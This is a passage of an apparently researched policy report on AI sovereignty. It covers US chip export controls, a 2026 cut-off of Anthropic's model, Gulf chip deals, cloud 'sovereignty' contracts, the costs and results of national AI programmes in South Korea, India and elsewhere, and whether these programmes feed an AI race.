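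In November the United States tried to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the American term "superintelligence" and to the risk that the pact would limit their freedom to regulate. These objections concern what Europe might have to accept and do not affect Viola's request.

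Reiners wants Washington to give the guarantee, partly because he expects Europeans to turn to Chinese open-weight models without it. A guarantee could usefully promise notice, consultation and time to switch. But it would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which was the ground for the June order.

### Chip licences from Biden to Trump

For chips, a cut-off is more likely to mean a licence that arrives late or not at all. The Biden administration tried to set in advance how many chips each country could have through its AI Diffusion Rule, announced on 13 January 2025, which divided the world into three tiers. According to GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far*, close allies such as Canada and Britain faced few limits, while rivals such as China and Russia could buy nothing. Most countries fell in between and faced caps. GeekWire lists Switzerland, Poland,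 Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among them. The rule split the European Union, putting ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The standard allocation for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. American cloud companies could apply to build beyond that, within further limits.

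Chip and cloud companies fought the rule. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, Microsoft accepted the need to keep advanced chips from adversaries and wanted to retain parts of the rule. But it objected to the caps, which it said would let China spread its own AI technology in the capped countries as it had once spread its 5G equipment. Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it was announced as misguided and a threat to America's lead. Both companies stood to lose sales, since Microsoft had data centres in several of the capped countries and Nvidia made the chips. But the warning about China also had some merit, because a customer that has used up its American quota has a reason to look elsewhere. Allies protested too. Virkkunen and another commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not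 a security risk, which Virkkunen repeated almost word for word after the Anthropic shutdown.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The caps never took effect, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from an American law firm, reports that it was unclear during that period which parts still applied.

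The rule that formally removed it took effect on 19 November 2026 and also deleted an export category for the weights of AI models. The deletion probably gives customers of hosted models little protection, because the June controls came in a letter to one company and Commerce could presumably send another.

The new rule has two main targets. The first is data centres anywhere in the world that rent American chips to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A licence is required above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together. The second is the risk that chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil end up in China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these five countries, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. For those customers,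 monthly reports are enough, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

A Brazilian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence for chips that Amazon could install in Brazil without one. This favours American-run data centres, whose operators must obey American orders, and makes domestic ownership harder in five countries that had been free to buy. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter licensing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is unusual, and it makes it harder for a foreign buyer to know whom in Washington to persuade.

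### The Gulf's terms

The Gulf states have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and they have negotiated over them more openly than anyone else. The clearest example is Qatar's agreement, which the Department of Commerce announced on 23 November 2026. Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

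The Emirates and Saudi Arabia made their deals earlier. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American firms. That same week, Nvidia agreed to supply Saudi Arabia's state-backed HUMAIN, starting with 18,000 chips. The Commerce Department did not grant G42 and HUMAIN their first large approvals until November 2025, when it authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each. It attached security and reporting requirements, and the Qatari terms follow the same pattern.

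All of these figures are maximums, and deliveries are harder to trace. In one of the few public counts, Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the Emirates and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than the chips in the headline agreements, so the two amounts combined were a small part of the total announced in May. Shipments in 2026 may have narrowed the gap.

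Qatar did well by comparison. A third of its chips may go to its national company, QAI, compared with the fifth reported for G42. Those 100,000 chips are twice the number of H100s that a middle-tier country could have imported under Biden's standard cap. If relations with Washington soured, QAI could keep using the chips it had already installed. The other 200,000 would also be in Qatar, but their American operators would have to follow an order to stop serving a customer, as Anthropic did. Because the authorisations run through 2028, Washington can withhold any chips not yet delivered if it finds a breach or changes its mind.

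Few countries can pay for such terms. The US Commerce Department describes the agreement as a successor to a 2025 economic partnership with Qatar that it values at $1.2 trillion or more, including Qatari investment in the United States.

### What a contract can protect

A government without that kind of money has to rely more on its contract with the supplier. American cloud companies have sold "sovereign" services in Europe since about 2020, at first to meet privacy law. *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South* (Sukumar, 2025) describes how the companies repackaged these services after Trump returned to office, when European customers began to worry that their service would be cut off.

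Microsoft made the most extensive promises. In April 2025 it promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. It also promised a European board to oversee its data centres there, a back-up copy of its code in Switzerland, and arrangements for European partners to take over if it had to stop service. That June it added several sovereign cloud products. In some, European staff control remote access to the systems. In others, the customer runs Microsoft's software on its own premises, or a local company, such as Bleu in France or Delos in Germany, operates the service.

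Critics call such offers "sovereignty washing" because an American company that promises to keep data in Europe is still subject to American law. They note that US authorities can demand data under the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Microsoft answers that it challenges improper demands and lets customers hold their own encryption keys, so it would have no readable data to hand over. But in June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director of Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had not happened. Sukumar also worries that isolated national clouds will encourage governments in developing countries to take control of their part of the internet.

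Encryption protects a customer's secrets but doesn't keep a service running. The case that most alarmed Europeans about losing service involved the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his email after Washington sanctioned him over his investigation of Israel. Sukumar writes that Microsoft restricted it, while Microsoft says that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court. These statements can both be true if Khan lost his email but the court kept its other services. This kind of power isn't only American. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, reportedly to comply with European sanctions.

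Microsoft's promise to sue would have given little immediate help in a case like the one in June 2026. The directive arrived late on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once, and Anthropic complied while disagreeing publicly. A court challenge takes days at best, and the service stays off in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. The arrangements with European partners would help more, if the partner already has the code, the machines and staff who have practised running them alone. Google sells a version of its cloud that needs no connection to the company or the internet, and a customer already running its systems on it wouldn't notice a cut-off until it needed an update.

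These protections cover the cloud but not the models a customer rents through it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 on their clouds, and Anthropic had to restore it on each of them when the controls ended. A European ministry that used the model through Microsoft would have kept its documents and email in June but lost access to the model.

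## What national programmes cost, what they have produced, and whether they add to a race

A country can avoid the kind of loss that Anthropic's customers suffered in June 2026 by running a model that no foreign government can withdraw, either one it trains at home or one it downloads. Training one takes less computing than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

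### The price of a training run

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a fairly low rent for an H100, the run costs roughly $140 million.

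South Korea's government pays more per hour, but for newer chips. An official put the rent for one team's chips at about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). Each team gets around 1,000 Nvidia B200s, so the price is nearly $7 per chip-hour. A B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100, so the same run would cost about $210 million in Korea.

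The largest models probably cost more. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that saying "most" Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more. If Fable 5 used three times 10²⁶, a case he considers, training it would cost about $420 million at $2 an hour. A newcomer would also waste more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

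Each of these prices covers one successful training run. They leave out failed runs, staff, data, the computers needed to run the model for users, and the next model, which a country would need within about a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a small part of it on final training runs for released models. Data can also cost more than the run. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that Korea has set aside 800 billion won ($590 million) for training data in its next project, about four times the $140 million.

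Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. At that rate, they spend $140 million in under two hours. Much of the money goes on data centres that serve customers, so a country can train a good model without matching it. Matching the companies' pace of experiments year after year would be harder.

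### South Korea's contest

South Korea has tried to build sovereign AI cheaply by making its companies compete. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the government announced the project in June 2025 and chose five teams from 15 applicants that August: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The state supplied chips and data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The government planned to drop one team roughly every six months until two remained.

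The teams were to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert review for 35 and users' experience for 25.

LG won the first evaluation, in January 2026, with 90.2 points. NC AI came last and was eliminated. Naver scored well enough to stay, but the science ministry disqualified it because its model included two encoders from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. These separate networks turn pictures and sound into a form the language model can process, and Naver had left their weights unchanged.

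The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry let teams use open-source tools but required them to design the model themselves, train all of it from newly initialised weights, and keep it free of any outside licence that could limit Korea's control. In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that borrowing encoders was common practice, but he objected that Naver had used someone else's training without doing its own.

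Naver answered that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. Kan and colleagues add that the government did not decide what teams could borrow until after they had submitted their models. Ryu replied that Naver had never asked, and that its explanation arrived after the judging had ended. He also more or less conceded that the old rule was vague by promising more specific standards, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

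The decision makes sense if the aim is to teach Korean engineers to build every part of a model. It did much less to protect against a cut-off, since Alibaba can't recall weights Naver already downloaded, and the ministry accepted that the encoders carried no licence restriction. Naver declined to reapply. It has since won a separate state contract to build a cybersecurity model, and NAVER Cloud (2026) announced in June that it was working with Nvidia to improve its Korean-language models.

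The August evaluation caused a bigger row, when the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff that had joined the contest to fill the empty place. It did so although the company's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The ministry announced that this score placed the model tenth in the world and first among those from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Kan and colleagues put the computing cost, including experiments, at about $15 million.

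Ryu explained that Motif had scored lower on usability and practical application. Kan and colleagues found the result baffling. Users knew whose model they were testing, which may have helped the famous companies, and experts graded vague criteria such as "future plans". Some critics suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation. Usability is a fair criterion for a programme meant to put Korean AI into offices and hospitals, but the state has now withdrawn its chips from the team that achieved the most with them.

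LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry expects to name two winners in February 2027. Kan and colleagues estimate the total budget at about $350 million. The state had spent roughly 200 billion won ($150 million) by late September 2026, when 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’* (2026) reported that the programme was under review.

That review led to a second, much larger project, due to start in March 2027. The government has budgeted 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for it, including the cost of 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and wants companies to match the sum. It had not paid out any of this money by October. With 1,000 B200s, a team can perform about 1.4×10²⁵ operations in six months, a seventh of Kaplan's figure. With 10,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁶ in a little over four months, even if the new chips were no faster. Ryu still calls it unrealistic to compete with the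 American companies on equal terms. He says the aim is a model close to the best Chinese open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

### Five programmes compared

Public funding for AI is hard to compare across countries because governments announce totals that mix new money with old and public money with private. The table separates what each government has pledged from what it is known to have spent or awarded. The figures for India, France, the EU and Canada run to early 2026.

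| Programme | Public money pledged | Known spending or awards | What it has produced | Measured performance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About $350 million for the contest; $3.5 billion for the frontier project | About $150 million | Open-weight models from LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif | All four above 31 on the Artificial Analysis index; Motif 3 at 47 | SK Telecom's services; Upstage's link with the Daum web portal |
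| India | ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years | About ₹970 crore ($110 million) in revised budgets for the first two years | Subsidised pool of some 38,000 chips; Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models | Near open models of similar size, in Sarvam's own tests | Voice and language services; little public data |
| France | Up to €10 billion from the state bank Bpifrance by 2029, for AI companies generally | Bpifrance's stake in Mistral, size undisclosed | Mistral's models, mostly with private money | Mistral Large 3 ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where users vote, in December 2025 | Armed forces; large firms such as BNP Paribas |
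| European Union | €50 billion towards InvestAI's €200 billion target, with €20 billion planned for gigafactories | About €500 million for the JUPITER supercomputer, shared with Germany | 19 "AI factories" selected around public supercomputers; small multilingual models | Well below the frontier | Researchers and start-ups |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | Up to C$240 million awarded to Cohere | Computing for Cohere; grants for public machines | Cohere's models trail the frontier | Companies; a 2025 agreement with the federal government |

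If the Korean ministry is right that Motif 3 led every model from outside the United States and China in August 2026, then Mistral, Cohere and Sarvam all scored below 47 at that point. A team with $15 million of computing had overtaken Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in one funding round in 2025, so money alone evidently doesn't explain the ranking. One index doesn't show which company is more useful to its customers, however, and Mistral has many more of them.

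Europe's gigafactories show how long it can take to turn a pledge into computing capacity. The Commission announced them in February 2025 as sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and by that June companies and governments had proposed 60 sites. The Union then had to change its supercomputing law before it could fund them, which took until January 2026. In Canada, the award to Cohere pays for capacity in a data centre operated by CoreWeave, an American company, so some of the public money meant for sovereign computing goes to an American supplier. Cohere sells both as a sovereign supplier and as a partner in an approved American package.

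### India's argument about what to build

India has debated whether to train large models at all more openly than most countries. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, said in 2024 that India should leave large models to "the big boys in the Valley". He wanted Indian companies to use those models to produce training data for small ones, and to concentrate on applications for farmers, patients and schoolchildren. The government's Economic Survey of January 2026 similarly favoured many small models for particular tasks.

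Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the American search company Perplexity, replied that Nilekani was wrong to steer Indians away from learning to train models, and that India should both train models and build on existing ones. The government moved towards that view after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. Within days the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised that India would build its own model.

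Building a model from scratch can also reduce the cost of processing local languages. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and suppliers charge by the token. Models trained mostly on English tend to split Hindi or Tamil into more tokens, so the same sentence costs more to process. A developer who trains from scratch can design a method that uses fewer tokens for these languages, while one who fine-tunes a foreign model mostly has to keep its existing method.

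Sarvam, the start-up that received the largest share of the state's chips, has tried both routes. In May 2025 it released a model built on one of Mistral's, and Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, called its few hundred early downloads embarrassing. It then trained two models from scratch, with a subsidy of about ₹99 crore ($12 million), and released them in 2026. That is cheap enough to make Srinivas's "both" a serious option. But answering Nilekani's question about who will use the models would require usage figures, which neither Sarvam nor the government has published.

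### Open weights as the cheaper route

A country that only wants a working model on its own machines can download an open one instead of training its own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for this in July 2024, when he released Llama 3.1. He wrote that organisations want to control their own future, and that an open model lets them avoid depending on a supplier that can change its terms. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public library of open models, makes a similar argument and adds that outsiders can inspect such models and that small ones are good enough for many jobs.

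Meta has since moved away from open release. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and in April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. A ministry that planned around Llama in 2024 has therefore already seen its supplier become less open. Hugging Face still argues for open models, though it makes its money from people who use them.

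The performance gap between open-weight and closed models is currently small. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. That lag hardly matters for most public services. Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, which is more serious for an agency defending a power grid against attackers who may have newer tools.

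But the best open models are Chinese, and their makers could stop releasing them. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, since 2025. Licences are also becoming more restrictive. Kan and colleagues note that a company earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement before offering Moonshot's Kimi K3. If releases stopped, a model a year out of date would still be far better than none, but relying on it would be inconvenient in many offices and dangerous in some.

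Foreign open models also compete with national ones in their home markets. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, conceded in September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, according to *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (서, 2026). He now cares more about the contest producing models that people choose than about gaining a few more points on a benchmark.

### Duplication and the price of a fallback

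Helberg complains about dozens of national copies, and some Koreans see similar duplication within their own country. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, whom Lee interviewed, warned against paying twice for the same datasets now that Korea has two programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and ministries to pick whichever model is best, and asks why the state should keep funding the weaker one. The contestants themselves told the government that spreading chips across rival teams wouldn't close the gap with the frontier.

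Supporters reply that a national model is a fallback, like insurance that people buy without expecting to need it. Korea's contest costs a modest $350 million over two and a half years, or less than $3 a year per resident. The frontier project would cost about $67 per resident, not counting companies' contributions.

The case for a national model as insurance against an American cut-off is weaker than its supporters tend to admit, because a downloaded copy of the Chinese model Kimi would also keep working and would cost Korea nothing to train. Korea's extra spending gives it people who can build the next version if American and Chinese companies both stop supplying models, and a model whose training it can vouch for. These benefits matter mainly for defence and other sensitive work. They justify one or two small teams that keep training models, on Motif's scale, more easily than a $3.5 billion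 attempt to catch up.

A fallback also needs people who use it regularly. If no hospital or ministry has connected its software to the national model, switching in an emergency could take months, however good the model is.

### More developers, more danger?

Some AI safety researchers have a different objection to national programmes: each new developer makes it harder for all developers to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team with a close rival is tempted to cut *s* to win. Adding teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Hostility between teams can also raise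 it.

Cheap training also makes an international limit on AI harder to enforce. Many proposals for one depend on counting chips, because large clusters are hard to hide. backslashN called the 10²⁶ figure bad news for such schemes, since smaller clusters than their designers assumed might be enough. Nesov thought it depended on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the price Korea pays for chips, Motif's $15 million would buy about seven times that many operations.

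Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research and now a leading voice on its dangers, thinks capable middle powers could help slow an AI race. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes that they pool money, talent and computing to develop advanced AI. A group with its own strong models would have less reason to accept whatever the US or China decided, and could offer to hold back if those countries did too. Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI also want middle powers to act, but by pressing for a ban on superintelligence through trade restrictions and diplomacy, which don't require a frontier model.

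No programme in the table is close enough to the frontier for the racing model to apply in its simple form. A team that can't win gives the leader no reason to cut corners, so OpenAI is unlikely to skip a safety test because of Upstage. The same gap weakens Bengio's argument, since a country can't use a frontier model as a bargaining chip if it doesn't have one. The Korean frontier project might change this if it reached its goal, and Bae already describes frontier AI as a national strategic asset. But the project's target is the best Chinese open models, which are also improving.

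Scher's objection applies today, because a treaty with a low limit would have to cover training runs in Korea and probably India, regardless of how those countries ranked. National programmes also create companies and ministries that have a reason to oppose such a limit.

Korea may contribute more to the race through its data centres than through its models. Its companies announced $919 billion of data-centre investment in July 2026, and Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Korea's strongest leverage is its memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and a threat to slow those deliveries would worry Washington far more than a Korean model ranked tenth.
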